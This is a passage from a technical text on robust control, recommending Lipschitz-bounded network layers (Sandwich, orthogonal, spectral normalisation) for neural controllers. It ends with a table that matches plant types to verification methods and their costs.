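
Sandwich layers are the best default for a new controller that needs a low Lipschitz bound, and orthogonal layers are a reasonable alternative at higher bounds. The Julia package RobustNeuralNetworks.jl provides Sandwich layers and a worked example for reinforcement learning. Spectral normalisation is still adequate for networks that can have a high Lipschitz bound or whose output can be rescaled, such as a Lyapunov function. The table matches common situations with methods from this and earlier sections.

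| Plant | Network | Guarantee wanted | Method | Cost and limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any, even without a model | New feedforward controller | Limited change in action per sensor error | Sandwich layers | Slightly slower training; too low a bound hurts performance |
| Any, even without a model | Trained controller with a few layers of up to about 100 neurons | Limited change in action per sensor error | LipSDP on the exported weights | Usually seconds; the bound may turn out too high |
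| Stable, with known gain | Any depth | Stability from every starting state | Small gain with Sandwich layers | Very weak controller if the plant's gain is high |
| Unstable, with a linear model | Two or three hidden layers | Region of attraction | Capped hidden layers and a linear matrix inequality | Needs a solver; covers only the linear model |
| Nonlinear, with known equations and up to about eight states | V with one to three smooth hidden layers | Invariant region under bounded disturbances | Lipschitz-bounded V and branch-and-bound | From under a second for two states to 9.5 hours for eight |
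| Known model with few states | Small controller, continuous or not | States and actions within limits despite persistent sensor errors | Bound propagation and an invariant set | Number of boxes grows steeply with the number of states |
| Camera input, no usable model | Convolutional controller | Lower sensitivity to image changes | Orthogonal or Sandwich layers | No closed-loop proof; robustness has to be tested with attacks |
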